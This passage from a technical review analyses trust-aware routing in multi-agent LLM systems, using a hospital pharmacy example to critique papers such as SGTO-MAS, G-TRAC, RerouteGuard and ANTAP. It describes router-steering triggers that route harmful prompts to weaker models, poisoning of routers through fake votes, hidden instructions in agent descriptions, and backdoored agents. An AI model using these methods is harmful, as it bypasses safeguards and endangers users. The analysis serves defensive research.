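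### Number and identity are separate questions

Suppose 19 agents in the hospital's pool each have a 1% chance of being compromised and one has a 50% chance. The table shows the probability that at least one active agent is compromised.

| Active subset | Risk |
|---|---|
| All 20 agents | 59% |
| The 19 good agents | 17% |
| Four agents, including the bad one | 51% |
| Four agents picked at random | 13% |
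| Four good agents | 4% |

Removing the one bad agent lowers the risk from 59% to 17%, even though 19 agents stay active. Cutting the set to four barely helps if the bad agent is still in it. A random set of four has an average risk of 13% because it includes the bad agent only a fifth of the time. For SGTO-MAS, Jamshidi compares a carefully chosen set with activating every agent. This changes both how many agents are active and which ones, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

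A router that selects agents only by suitability could do worse than random choice. If the bad agent is the drug-interaction specialist, the router may select it for every drug-interaction query, and a set of four would then have a 51% risk on each one. The router can avoid this only if it has evidence about the agent's risk, and the agent's record on harmless queries may not provide that.

An agent's role also affects how much adding honest agents can help, because they don't dilute an attacker's influence if the attacker writes the answer. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) measured harmful outputs in groups of two to eight agents, with and without one compromised member. The compromised agent raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded by 14 to 32 percentage points at every size tested. It was the "solver" in one design and the "synthesizer" in the other, so it probably influenced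 the final output heavily.

### The verifier that a small subset leaves out

A router that calls as few agents as possible may leave out one that would have caught a mistake. Suppose a specialist and a verifier each have an independent 10% chance of being compromised. An honest verifier catches 70% of the specialist's harmful answers, and a compromised one lets them all through. If the verifier can only block answers, adding it reduces the chance of a harmful answer from 10% to 3.7%, even though the chance that at least one agent is compromised rises from 10% to 19%.

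Adding a verifier raises the risk instead of lowering it if the verifier can rewrite the answer. A compromised verifier can then cause harm even when the specialist is honest, and the chance of a harmful answer rises to 12.7%. The verifier should therefore be able to object to an answer but not replace it. The system also has to act on the objection, because an orchestrator can receive the safer advice and still not follow it.

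Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, measured how far checking can make up for a faulty agent. They put one faulty agent into each of six systems, which had two to five agents and ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts.

Performance fell by 23.7% in systems where agents worked in a chain, by 10.5% where they talked as equals and by 5.5% in hierarchies. Huang and colleagues think hierarchies did best because an agent at the top compares several versions of the work. Other explanations are possible, because there were only two systems of each type and they also differed in size and roles. The paper's conclusion also gives larger falls for hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2%, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

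They then added two defences to one of the chains, a programming team of an analyst, a coder and a tester. For the first, they told the existing agents to challenge each other's work. For the second, they added an inspector that read every message and corrected errors. The table shows the percentage of programming problems the team solved when they attacked the coder with AutoTransform, which gives it faulty instructions, and AutoInject, which inserts errors. He and colleagues also used both attacks to test A-Trust. Without any fault, the team solved 76.2%.

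| Defence | Faulty instructions | Inserted errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Agents challenge each other | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 75.0 | 73.8 |

Before Huang and colleagues added any defences, the team lost more than 30 points even though it had a tester. A checking agent therefore isn't enough if its instructions don't lead it to question what it receives. With both defences, the team recovered 96.4% of the loss from faulty instructions and about 93% of the loss from inserted errors.

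Telling the existing agents to challenge each other, without adding another agent, recovered 83% of the loss in one case and 88% in the other. A small set of agents can therefore keep much of the benefit of checking if at least one of them can judge the others' work. The hospital will probably recover less, because medical advice is harder to check than a program, which a tester can run.

The inspector in this experiment could rewrite messages, which is the dangerous arrangement in the example above. Huang and colleagues didn't test a compromised inspector, so the results don't show what one would do. They found that faults caused more damage in agents that direct others. One system solved 25.3% of problems when the fault was in the agent giving instructions and 29.3% when it was in the agent carrying them out. Another solved 22.0% when the fault was in the product manager and 26.8% when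 it was in the engineer. A verifier with power over the whole team would need at least as much scrutiny as the agents it checks.

### Each outside provider also sees the query

The hospital sends the query to every agent it calls, whether it combines their answers by vote or with another aggregator. Suppose the agents come from different companies, and each company has an independent 1% chance of eventually leaking what it received. The chance of at least one leak is about 4% with 4 companies and 18% with 20.

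For privacy, the number of providers matters, not the number of agents. If one company runs three agents, it sees the query whether one or all three are called, so dropping two helps little. The three agents may also share weaknesses if they all use that company's model, in which case they add little to a vote. Using agents from three companies makes the vote more useful but gives the patient's data to two more companies.

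The hospital could avoid this trade-off by running open models from several developers on its own computers. The models would differ, and no outside provider would see the record. But these models may be less accurate on rare interactions than the outside specialist, which would lead to more errors even without an attack and make the vote less reliable.

Another option is to call the verifier only when the specialist recommends changing the prescription. If that happens on 20% of queries, an average of 1.2 agents see each query instead of two. But a compromised specialist could then avoid the check by reporting that a dangerous prescription is safe. Also checking a random share of the "no change" answers would catch some of these cases, but each check would send another patient's details to the verifier's provider.

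## How can the three aims be combined in one rule?

A router with estimates of suitability, trust and exposure still needs a rule for trading them off. It can combine them in a weighted sum. It can set a hard limit on one, such as exposure, and optimise the other two within that limit. Or it can discard every option for which another is at least as good on all three and better on at least one, and leave a person to choose among the rest.

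### Weights, limits and undominated options

Suppose the hospital trusts four agents equally and rates their suitability and exposure from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Suitability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Outside specialist | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Drug-database agent | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| In-house generalist | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Older in-house assistant | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A weighted sum scores each agent as suitability minus $w$ times exposure. The specialist scores $0.9 - 0.8w$ and the generalist $0.6 - 0.1w$, so the generalist scores higher when $w$ is above about 0.43. The hospital may have no basis for preferring one weight to another, yet the query goes to the specialist at a weight of 0.4 and to the generalist at 0.5.

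In a weighted sum, a very good result on one aim can make up for a very bad one on another. *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (Chu, Xiang and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem in a router that weighs speed against answer quality when choosing among interchangeable providers of one tool, such as web search. Suppose the router scores each provider as 0.4 times quality minus 0.6 times delay, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An instant provider with a quality of 0.1 scores 0.04, while the slowest provider, with a quality of 0.65, scores −0.34. The router would pick the instant provider even though its answers are nearly useless. Chu and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every choice of weights.

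They divide instead of subtracting:

$$V_i = \frac{u_i}{1+\tau_i/L}$$

Here $u_i$ is quality, $\tau_i$ is delay and $L$ is the delay the operator considers acceptable. If quality is near zero, the score is near zero however fast the provider is. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the providers' accuracy ranged from 12% to 64%, and the paper reports gains of up to 18 percentage points from avoiding the failure. The router's accuracy was 60%, so always using the best provider would have been more accurate but sometimes too slow.

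A hard limit prevents one aim from compensating for another. If the hospital limits exposure to 0.5, the specialist is excluded however skilled it is, and the database agent is chosen as the most suitable of the rest. A weighted sum would never pick the database agent, because it beats the generalist only when $w$ is below 0.25 and the specialist only when $w$ is above 0.67.

The third approach doesn't require choosing a weight or a limit in advance. Li and colleagues compare routers by accuracy and cost, and say that one option dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The generalist dominates the older assistant on suitability and exposure. The other three agents form the *Pareto front*, the set of options that no other option dominates.

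A Pareto front rules out clearly worse agents but doesn't choose among the rest, and it rules out fewer as the number of aims grows. In a pool of 20 agents with independent scores, an average of 3.6 would remain with two aims and 7.3 with three. The pharmacist can't choose among seven agents for every query. A front is more useful when the hospital sets its policy and wants to see how much trust and role suitability it could gain by accepting more exposure to attack.

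Weights and limits are equivalent when the limit applies to an average. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) proves that a router with a budget for average cost does best by maximising estimated quality minus $\lambda$ times estimated cost, with $\lambda$ tuned until spending matches the budget. If the hospital limits *average* exposure to 0.5, its best policy is to send 57% of queries to the specialist and 43% to the generalist. Average suitability is then 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the database agent. But 57% of patients have their records handled at an exposure of 0.8. A limit on each query prevents this but lowers average suitability by 0.07.

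The matching weight is also the limit's *shadow price*, the rate at which suitability rises when the limit is loosened slightly. Here it is 0.43, so raising the average limit from 0.5 to 0.6 would add about 0.04 to suitability. *Online Linear Programming for Multi-Objective Routing in LLM Serving* (2026) uses shadow prices to show operators which limit is constraining a system, although its limits are on computing capacity and its tests were simulations.

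### Why a limit needs a margin

A router uses estimates to check whether an option meets a limit, so picking the best option that passes favours those with overly optimistic estimates. Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, measured how often this goes wrong. They capped the error rate on answered queries and set a minimum share of queries the router had to answer. They then picked the cheapest router that met both limits on an audit sample and tested it on new queries.

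Across 19 groups of tasks, at least one router passed the audit in 92% of cases, but 32% of the chosen routers then broke a limit on the new queries, by an average of 3.2 percentage points. When Hu and colleagues required routers to beat both limits by 10 points and accepted a somewhat higher cost, 1.8% of the chosen routers failed, and at least one router still qualified in 86% of cases.

*Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) builds such a margin into the router. The router limits the probability of failing the user, adds a safety margin for uncertain estimates and adjusts its choices as violations accumulate. Both methods learn from graded answers. The hospital would find it harder to set a margin for exposure, because a leak that nobody notices can't be graded.

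A limit can also apply to what an agent may do rather than whether it runs. In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, an agent gets a capability, such as calling a tool or sending messages, only if its overall trust passes a threshold and each type of trust the capability requires passes its own threshold. The system repeats this check at every step and withdraws the capability if the agent no longer passes. If opening patient records required a separate threshold for past leaks, good answers couldn't make up for a leak, but the specialist could still answer questions that don't need the records.

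### G-TRAC: limit the risk, then find a fast path

*Trust-Aware Routing for Distributed Generative AI Inference at the Edge* (Nguyen and Elmroth, 2026) presents G-TRAC, which sets a hard limit on risk and then looks for the fastest route within it. It was built for a model too large for a phone, so several devices each hold some of its layers. Each generated token must pass through all the chosen devices in order. The method could also route work through a chain of agents, but the tests cover only devices.

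Each device $p$ has a trust score $r_p$, which G-TRAC treats as the probability that the device does its part. If failures are independent, the whole chain works with a probability equal to the product of the scores. For a risk limit $\epsilon$, the router should solve

$$\min_\pi \sum_{p\in\pi} C_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \prod_{p\in\pi} r_p \ge 1-\epsilon, \qquad C_p = \ell_p + (1-r_p)\,T_{\text{timeout}}$$

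where $\pi$ is a chain, $\ell_p$ is a device's usual delay and $T_{\text{timeout}}$ is the time lost when it fails.

No known algorithm solves this problem efficiently in every case, so G-TRAC replaces the limit on the chain with a stricter limit on each device. If a chain has at most $K_{\max}$ devices, it's enough for each one to have a trust score of at least

$$\tau = (1-\epsilon)^{1/K_{\max}}$$

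With at most four devices and a 5% risk limit, this floor is 0.987. G-TRAC removes every device below the floor and runs Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm on the rest. This can exclude chains that meet the risk limit. For example, a chain with scores of 0.98, 1, 1 and 1 has a risk of only 2%, but its weakest device is below the floor.

Nguyen and Elmroth split GPT-2 Large across 336 simulated devices running on 12 real machines. Some devices were fast but failed 20% to 35% of the time, some were slow and almost never failed, and some were fairly fast and never failed. The table shows the results for 100 requests of 50 tokens each. LARAC, a standard method, adds weighted risk to delay and adjusts the weight as it searches.

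| Method | Requests completed | Average seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest path | Under 20% | 3.5 |
| Most reliable path | 100% | 4.4 |
| LARAC | Under 40% | 3.0 |
| G-TRAC | Slightly under 100% | 2.4 |

G-TRAC clearly beat routing by speed alone, but these results are weaker evidence that a hard limit beats a weight. LARAC completed all its requests at 20 tokens. If the risk per token stayed the same, it should have completed roughly 90% or more at 50 tokens, so something other than length probably contributed to its collapse. G-TRAC can also replace a failed device once and retry, and the paper doesn't specify whether the other methods could.

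The cost $C_p$ already penalises unreliable devices heavily. With the 25-second timeout used in the tests, a device with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a trust score of 0.9 has a $C_p$ of 2.6 seconds, while one with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a score of 0.99 has a $C_p$ of 0.55 seconds. Minimising $C_p$ without a minimum trust score might therefore have worked nearly as well, but the fastest-path baseline didn't test this because it used only the raw delay.

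The tests also used a floor of 0.96. For the longest possible chain, 12 devices, this guarantees only a risk below 39%. Even that guarantee depends on treating trust scores as probabilities. G-TRAC adds 0.03 to a score after a success and subtracts 0.2 after a failure, so a device that fails 5% of the time can reach a score of 1. When it fails, its score drops to 0.8, below the floor. It then can't raise its score again, because devices earn trust only by taking part in successful chains.

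The product formula would suit the hospital when any one agent can leak the record. To keep the risk from four agents below 5%, each would need a trust score of at least 0.987. Under the beta rule, an agent's lower bound reaches that level only after about 233 faultless outcomes, so the 5% limit might exclude every agent in a new pool.

### SRLA: capping one agent's influence

A different approach limits how much any one agent can affect the result. In *Game-Theoretic Multi-LLM Routing for Safer Agents in the Wild*, Wang, Shen and colleagues propose Stackelberg-Routed Leverage-Score Aggregation (SRLA). In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move before the others respond. SRLA fixes a set of parallel paths in advance, and each agent on them has a penalty that combines its prediction errors with congestion.

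Its central guarantee concerns the *price of anarchy*, the ratio of the total cost when everyone pursues their own interest to the lowest possible total. Suppose drivers choose between a motorway that always takes an hour and a shortcut that takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of them use it. If each driver picks the quicker road, they all end up on the shortcut and spend an hour. An even split would give the lowest possible average, 45 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3.

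Wang and colleagues claim that SRLA keeps this ratio below a constant, and that the bound also caps any single agent's worst-case influence. Their abstract doesn't give the constant. The usual theory isn't enough to support the claim, because it assumes that participants try to limit their own losses, and a compromised agent may accept any loss to cause harm. Even if the cap holds, it protects only the decision, because an agent with almost no influence on the answer can still leak the record it has read.

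### How SGTO-MAS scores a set of agents

Jamshidi's SGTO-MAS combines a weighted sum with hard limits, and it scores whole sets of agents. It begins with the threat vector

$$R_q = (\phi_{pi}, \phi_{hp}, \phi_{tm}, \phi_{dl})$$

whose entries estimate the query's risk of prompt injection, spreading hallucinations, tool misuse and data leakage. A weighted average of the four gives the query's overall risk, $\Omega_q$. The design also includes a smoothed version that blends each query's threats with those of earlier queries, which would understate the danger of an attack that follows a run of harmless ones.

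Multiplying the threats by an agent's vulnerabilities gives its exposure $E_i(q)$, as in the formula at the start. Jamshidi then defines a "security suitability" for each agent:

$$\Lambda_i(q) = \frac{T_i}{1+E_i(q)}$$

Suppose a web-search agent has a trust score of 0.9 and an exposure of 0.8, while an offline agent has 0.6 and 0.1. The web-search agent scores 0.9/1.8 = 0.50 and the offline agent scores 0.6/1.1 = 0.55, so the offline agent ranks higher despite its lower trust score.

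This ratio has the same form as the one Chu and colleagues use for delay, but exposure can't exceed 1, so it can at most halve an agent's score. An agent with a trust score of 0.9 and maximum exposure scores 0.45, which is more than an agent with a trust score of 0.4 and no exposure.

The ratio never enters the fitness function, which is what the search maximises. For a set $X$ of $K$ agents, that function is

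$$F(X) = \alpha\,ASB + \beta\,TR + \gamma\,CR + \eta\,QA - \delta\,HR - \epsilon\,TMR - \zeta\,DL - \kappa\,LC - \psi K$$

| Term | What it measures | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| ASB | Trust × (1 − exposure) | Average over agents |
| TR | Trust | Average over agents |
| CR | Past compatibility | Average over pairs |
| QA | Quality on past tasks | Average over agents |
| HR, TMR, DL | Risk of hallucination, tool misuse and leaks | Averages over agents |
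| LC | Running cost | Sum |
| K | Number of agents | Count |

ASB favours the offline agent much more strongly than the ratio does, scoring it 0.54 against 0.18 for the web-search agent. But TR counts trust a second time, regardless of exposure. On these two terms alone, the web-search agent scores higher if $\beta$ is more than 1.2 times $\alpha$. Jamshidi publishes no values for the weights, so readers can't repeat the calculation or tell which agent SGTO-MAS would rank higher.

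The formula also barely accounts for role suitability, because the query affects fitness only through its threats. A pharmacology specialist would get the same score for a question about doses as for one about contract law if both carried the same risks.

Jamshidi also gives a longer formula and calls it the final objective. It adds a reward for "collective intelligence", a weighted sum of the set's diversity, complementarity, synergy and agreement. Two penalties replace the one on $K$. One applies when the proportions of roles differ from a target, and the other when agents agree too much:

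$$GT = \max(0,\, C_w - \tau)\,(1 - DIV)$$

Here $C_w$ is the agents' agreement weighted by trust, $\tau$ is the highest acceptable agreement and $DIV$ is the agents' diversity. With an agreement of 0.98, a threshold of 0.90 and a diversity of 0.2, the penalty is 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.064. The penalty could help against agents that share a weakness. But $C_w$ compares the agents' responses, which don't exist until the agents have run. The paper doesn't explain what the search uses in their place, and its description of the search and list of weights both refer to the shorter formula.

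### Required roles, an exposure cap and a changing trust score

Each set must include at least one reasoner, one verifier and one agent with tools. Jamshidi requires an agent with tools because every query passes through a check on tool use. In the hospital, even a textbook question would then activate one, adding unnecessary exposure to attack.

Two hard limits apply to the whole set:

$$\sum_i x_i c_i \le B_{\max}, \qquad \sum_i x_i E_i(q) \le \mathcal{E}_{\max}$$

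where $x_i$ is 1 if agent $i$ is in the set and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its running cost. The exposure cap is the best-designed part of the rule for preventing leaks. It adds up exposures instead of averaging them, so each extra exposed agent uses up some of the allowance. If exposures were probabilities of compromise, their sum would never be less than the chance that at least one agent is compromised, even when the agents share weaknesses. But Jamshidi gives no value for the cap, so it may have been too loose to exclude any set.

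After each query, SGTO-MAS updates trust by exponential smoothing:

$$T_i(t+1) = \lambda T_i(t) + (1-\lambda)\big(S_i(t) - R_i(t)\big)$$

$S_i$ measures how well the agent followed the rules for its role. $R_i$ adds up penalties for hallucinations, unsafe tool use, leaks and following malicious instructions. To avoid trusting new agents too soon, Jamshidi defines a corrected score, $T_i(1-e^{-n_i/\varsigma})$, where $n_i$ is the number of past interactions. With $\varsigma$ at 10, an agent with a trust score of 0.9 after five interactions gets a corrected score of 0.35. However, the published fitness function uses the uncorrected score, so the correction doesn't affect which agents are selected.

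### The gorilla search

Gorilla Troops Optimization is a search method loosely modelled on how gorillas follow a leader or wander off. SGTO-MAS starts with 20 candidate sets and represents each as a list of 20 numbers, one per agent. For up to 30 rounds, every candidate moves either towards another candidate chosen at random or towards the best one so far:

$$X \leftarrow X + r\,(X_{\text{rand}} - X) \qquad \text{or} \qquad X \leftarrow X + \beta\,(X_{\text{best}} - X)$$

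Here $\beta$ is a step size, not the weight on trust. A sigmoid function converts each number to a value between 0 and 1, and an agent joins the set if its value exceeds 0.5. A repair step then adds missing roles and drops low-value agents until the set meets every limit.

According to the text, risky queries should make the search more cautious, keeping it close to trusted solutions, while safe queries allow wider exploration. The formulas do the opposite:

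$$\beta_q = \beta_0(1-\Omega_q), \qquad r_q = r_0(1+\Omega_q)$$

At an overall risk of 0.8, the pull towards the best solution falls to a fifth of its normal strength and the random moves become 80% larger. This error may not affect the final choice much, because these settings change how the search moves, not which set has the highest fitness.

A swarm search may be unnecessary for this pool. Of the roughly one million possible sets, 859,320 meet the role requirements. Only about 60,000 of the million have six agents or fewer. The shorter fitness function needs only simple arithmetic on stored numbers, so an ordinary computer could evaluate every set and find the best one. The swarm examines at most 620 candidates per query, and Jamshidi doesn't report comparing its choice with the best set, which would show how well the search works. A swarm would make more sense for a pool of hundreds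 of agents.

### What the experiment measured

Jamshidi tested SGTO-MAS on 500 queries, half ordinary and half containing one of five kinds of attack. The 20 agents ran on GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama models. SGTO-MAS selected an average of 4.04 agents: 1.54 reasoners, one verifier, one tool agent and 0.5 planners. The table compares it with other ways of choosing or coordinating agents, including versions of AutoGen and CAMEL, two frameworks in which agents work by conversing with each other.

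| Method | Accuracy | "Risk" | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTO-MAS | 0.842 | 0.301 | 24.1 |
| Full activation | 0.840 | 0.389 | 36.2 |
| Debate | 0.803 | 0.372 | 29.1 |
| CAMEL-style | 0.798 | 0.385 | 28.1 |
| AutoGen-style | 0.781 | 0.412 | 27.5 |
| Random selection | 0.745 | 0.498 | 22.8 |

SGTO-MAS matched the accuracy of full activation with a fifth of the agents and two-thirds of the time. Its accuracy was 0.002 higher, which amounts to one query in 500. Full activation did slightly better on the system's own decision score, at 0.532 against 0.528. The paper doesn't define accuracy, and it lists external correctness labels as future work, so it's unclear how Jamshidi decided which answers were right.

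The lower risk figure is weak evidence of security. It's the sum of four predefined indicators, for hallucination, tool misuse, leakage and exposure, and the search selects agents partly because they score low on these indicators. The threat model defines an attack success rate, the probability that the final response is unsafe, but the results don't include it. They include the fall in the decision score under attack, which ranged from 0.012 for spreading hallucinations to 0.020 for tool misuse. For leaks, they include only the average risk again. An agent that leaked a record unnoticed while answering well might not lower the decision score.

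The tests that removed parts of the system have the same problem. Without risk modelling, the decision score rose by 2.3% and risk rose by 40%, to 0.42. This risk is higher than under full activation, so the remaining terms apparently favoured agents with above-average risk. The result fits the worry that the most capable agents are also the most exposed, but the values for capability and exposure were both assigned in the experiment.

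Most of the risk terms are averages, so they can fall even when the overall risk rises. Suppose the hospital's specialist has a 40% chance of leaking a record. Adding three agents with a 5% chance each lowers the average from 0.40 to 0.14, but if the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak rises from 40% to 49%. The threat model also describes how attacks and hallucinations spread between pairs of agents. Including these effects would penalise larger sets, but the fitness function omits them.

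Averaging also makes the results for random selection hard to explain. Agents picked at random should have about the same average risk as the whole pool, yet the table gives 0.498 for random selection and 0.389 for full activation. The reported figure must include something the paper doesn't describe.

### Little sign of adaptation

Trust is one of the four terms in Jamshidi's decision score. Of the other three, quality stayed at 0.5 in every run, so it couldn't affect which response won, and agreement and estimated risk varied little. Jamshidi presents the correlation of 0.98 between trust and the score as evidence that trust guides the system to better decisions, but the score would follow trust closely whether or not the trusted agents gave better answers.

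Trust hardly varied. Its average across the runs was 0.4058 and its minimum was 0.4000, so at most 12% of runs could have had trust above 0.45. The experiment therefore can't show whether the trust update distinguishes good agents from bad ones.

The system also responded little to threats. The 500 runs produced 2,021 agent outputs and every run used at least four agents, so at least 479 runs used exactly four. The system is designed to call more agents on safe queries, but it could have done so in at most 21 runs. The risk figures also differed little between attacks and ordinary queries. Their averages were at most 0.043 apart, because a larger gap would have pushed the standard deviation across all runs above the reported 0.0215.

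Some of the reported numbers conflict. The largest set had six agents, but the maximums for each role add up to only five. The number of planners is always zero or one and averages 0.5, so its standard deviation should be 0.5, but the paper gives 0.1. These inconsistencies don't affect the logic of the method, but they are a reason to wait for a replication before relying on the results.

Jamshidi acknowledges several of the weaknesses. The models, prompts and threats were fixed, the risk components and weights were chosen in advance, and the constant quality and confidence values don't show whether the system can recognise a good answer. Disrupting the agents' consensus did the most damage of the four disturbances tested, lowering the decision score by 5.3% and raising risk by 15%. Jamshidi therefore wants stronger aggregation, as well as adaptive weights and less reliance on one central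 coordinator. The threat model also assumes that an attacker can't directly alter the trust scores or the selection procedure.

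## Can an attacker influence which agents are chosen?

In Jamshidi's threat model, an attacker can't alter the selection procedure. But a router's decision often depends on text that outsiders can write, such as the query and the agents' descriptions and display names. Some routers also learn from ratings that anyone can submit. An attacker who changes one of these inputs may be able to steer queries to an agent of their choice.

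An attacker gains more from steering the router when it calls fewer agents. Suppose an attacker runs one of the 20 agents in the hospital's pool, and every active agent has one vote. If all 20 are active, the attacker has one vote in 20 on every query. If the router picks four agents at random, the attacker has one vote in four on a fifth of the queries, so their average share is still one in 20. If they can make the router pick their agent every time, they have one vote in four on every query, or write every answer themselves if the router calls only one agent.

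In general, random selection gives the attacker an average share of $1/N$, and successful steering raises it to $1/K$. If the router normally avoids the attacker's agent, that agent's share starts below $1/N$, so the attacker gains more from steering.

### Steering through the query

*RerouteGuard* groups attacks on routers by aim: cost escalation, quality hijacking (getting worse answers) and safety bypass (reaching a model that is less likely to refuse). In all three, the attacker adds a short text, called a trigger, to the query. The trigger leaves the question unchanged but shifts the router's estimate of which model should answer.

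A safety bypass that sends a harmful prompt to a weaker model can make the attack much more likely to succeed. On the 250 harmful prompts in *RerouteGuard*, attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time against the strong model, GPT-4o, and 76% of the time against the weak one, Mixtral 8x7B. Routers can also send harmful prompts to the weaker model without any trigger. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), most prompts from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, went to Mistral-7B instead of GPT-4o.

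*Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) uses the term "control plane integrity" to mean that users can't influence routing decisions, and reports that open-source and commercial routers lacked it. The triggers it tested worked on any query and didn't make the answers worse, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

Routers differ greatly in how easily an attacker can steer them. In *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) attacked three RouteLLM routers, both during use and through their training data, to make them send simple questions to the expensive model. The table shows results for an attacker with no knowledge of the router's internals.

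| Router | Success with a trigger | Rise in strong model's predicted chance | Success after poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | 68.8% | 40 points | 97.9% |
| Matrix factorisation | 37.4% | 24 points | 85.9% |
| Similarity ranking | 30.2% | 15 points | 0–1.3% |

With full access to the language-model router, the attacker succeeded on 76.5% of simple questions, although the paper's introduction gives 72.8%. These success rates include any simple questions that would have gone to the expensive model without a trigger. The rise in that model's predicted chance of winning is therefore better evidence, and it ranks the routers in the same order. *RerouteGuard* reports 100% success against the same type of router on nearly every benchmark, but its routers already sent half of the ordinary queries to the expensive model.

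An attacker can poison routers that learn from votes on public sites such as Chatbot Arena. Lin and colleagues simulated an attacker who added a trigger to 10% of the simple queries in the training data and labelled them as wins for the strong model. The poisoned routers lost at most 4.8% of their accuracy on queries without the trigger, so ordinary monitoring might miss the attack. But an attacker would probably need thousands of fake votes to poison 10% of the simple queries in a dataset the size of RouteLLM's.

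Similarity ranking has no trained parameters to corrupt. Like the nearest-neighbour routers described earlier, it relies on similar past queries, and a short irrelevant trigger barely changes the matches. A simple router might therefore give the hospital some protection with little loss of accuracy. But Lin and colleagues warn that a carefully designed trigger could still succeed.

These attacks require someone to get the trigger into the query. For cost escalation and quality hijacking, *RerouteGuard* assumes that the attacker intercepts the query on its way to the router. In the hospital, such an attacker could already read the patient's record and change the question. The trigger is more likely to come from text that the pharmacist pastes into the query, such as a referral letter. Most of the experiments involve a choice between two models, so they are weaker evidence that an attacker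 could direct a query to one particular agent among 20.

*RerouteGuard* also tests a filter that screens queries before they reach the router. A trained model compares each new query with several ordinary ones, judges whether each pair is of the same kind, and flags the query if most of the pairs don't match. The filter caught over 99% of known attacks and flagged fewer than 2.5% of ordinary queries on average. If one query in 1,000 contains a trigger, that could mean about 25 false alarms for each real attack. The hospital could send flagged queries to its in-house generalist instead of rejecting them, so a false alarm would reduce accuracy somewhat, but the pharmacist would still get an answer.

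### False descriptions and measured competence

When a language model picks agents by reading their descriptions, a dishonest provider can exaggerate its agent's skills or hide an instruction in the description telling the model to select that agent. Alsheich and colleagues tested the hidden-instruction attack and built ANTAP (Automatic Non-Textual Agent Picker), a router that never reads descriptions.

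ANTAP gives every agent the same trusted test questions, 1,000 of them in the main experiments. An agent scores +1 on a question if it answers correctly and makes no unauthorised tool calls, and −1 otherwise. A fixed encoder turns each question into a vector of 768 numbers. ANTAP then fits a linear map from the question vectors to the agents' scores:

$$W = Y(QQ^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}Q, \qquad s = Wz$$

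Each row of $Y$ holds one agent's test scores, and each row of $Q$ is one question's vector. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$, which was 1 in the experiments, stops the map from fitting the test questions too closely. For a new query with vector $z$, the router predicts each agent's score and picks the agent with the highest one.

Suppose there are only two test questions, one about medicines with vector (1, 0) and one about law with vector (0, 1). A pharmacology agent that answers only the first correctly gets the row (0.5, −0.5) in $W$. A legal agent gets (−0.5, 0.5), and an agent that fails both gets (−0.5, −0.5). If a new query has the vector (0.8, 0.6), the three agents score 0.1, −0.1 and −0.7, so the pharmacology agent gets the query.

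Adding an agent requires only one round of testing and one matrix multiplication, because the rest of the formula depends on the questions alone. Choosing an agent took about 27 milliseconds, compared with 428 for the text-based router.

The main tests used four honest agents and one malicious agent, so random choice would have sent the malicious one 20% of queries. The text-based router, from AutoGen, used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to read the descriptions. EmbedLLM, the other baseline, learned a vector for each agent from the same test results that ANTAP used. The table shows the percentage of queries that went to the malicious agent. In the backdoor tests, that agent behaved normally until a trigger appeared, and the figures for those tests cover only queries with the trigger.

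| Attack | AutoGen | EmbedLLM | ANTAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| False description, MMLU | 75.3 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| False description, BIG-Bench Hard | 67.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Five backdoors, MMLU | 73.2–78.8 | 12.2–21.3 | 0.3–2.4 |

In the description tests, the malicious agent was a stand-in that failed every question, so ANTAP predicted low scores for it on every topic. EmbedLLM, which also learned from test results, mostly avoided it too. These tests are good evidence that a false description can't get an incompetent agent chosen. But an attacker with a capable agent doesn't need a false description. If the outside specialist is the best agent for drug interactions, ANTAP will send it those queries even if an attacker controls it.

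The result for AutoGen may also depend heavily on the set-up. A larger model might resist the planted instruction better. In separate tests that varied one feature of the system at a time, AutoGen's attack success rate in the default configuration was only 24.7%, close to what random choice would produce.

In the same series, as the pool grew from two agents to 19, the attack success rate rose from 33.9% to 34.9% for AutoGen and fell from 3.35% to 0.46% for ANTAP. With random choice, the rate would have fallen from 50% to 5%, so the larger pool explains most of ANTAP's improvement. AutoGen did worse relative to chance as the pool grew.

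In the backdoor tests, half of the calibration questions contained the trigger, so ANTAP had already recorded the agent's misconduct. The hospital wouldn't usually know an attacker's trigger in advance, so Alsheich and colleagues also calibrated ANTAP using only questions without triggers. The malicious agent still received at most 4.6% of the triggered queries. But this agent answered only about 33% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with about 71% for the best honest agent, so ANTAP could avoid it for its poor answers without detecting the backdoor. An attacker who put the same backdoor in an excellent agent would probably receive a much larger share of the triggered queries.

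Alsheich and colleagues also tested harmful requests, using 176 from the AgentHarm benchmark and a pool with no malicious agents. Some agents refused a given request and others complied, and the router was supposed to pick one that would refuse. In the results table, ANTAP sent 54.5% of requests to agents that complied, compared with 64.2% for EmbedLLM and 67.6% for AutoGen. In the text, the figures for the same test are 64.8%, 69.9% and 94.3%. The later experiments start from the table's figures for ANTAP and EmbedLLM, so those are probably correct.

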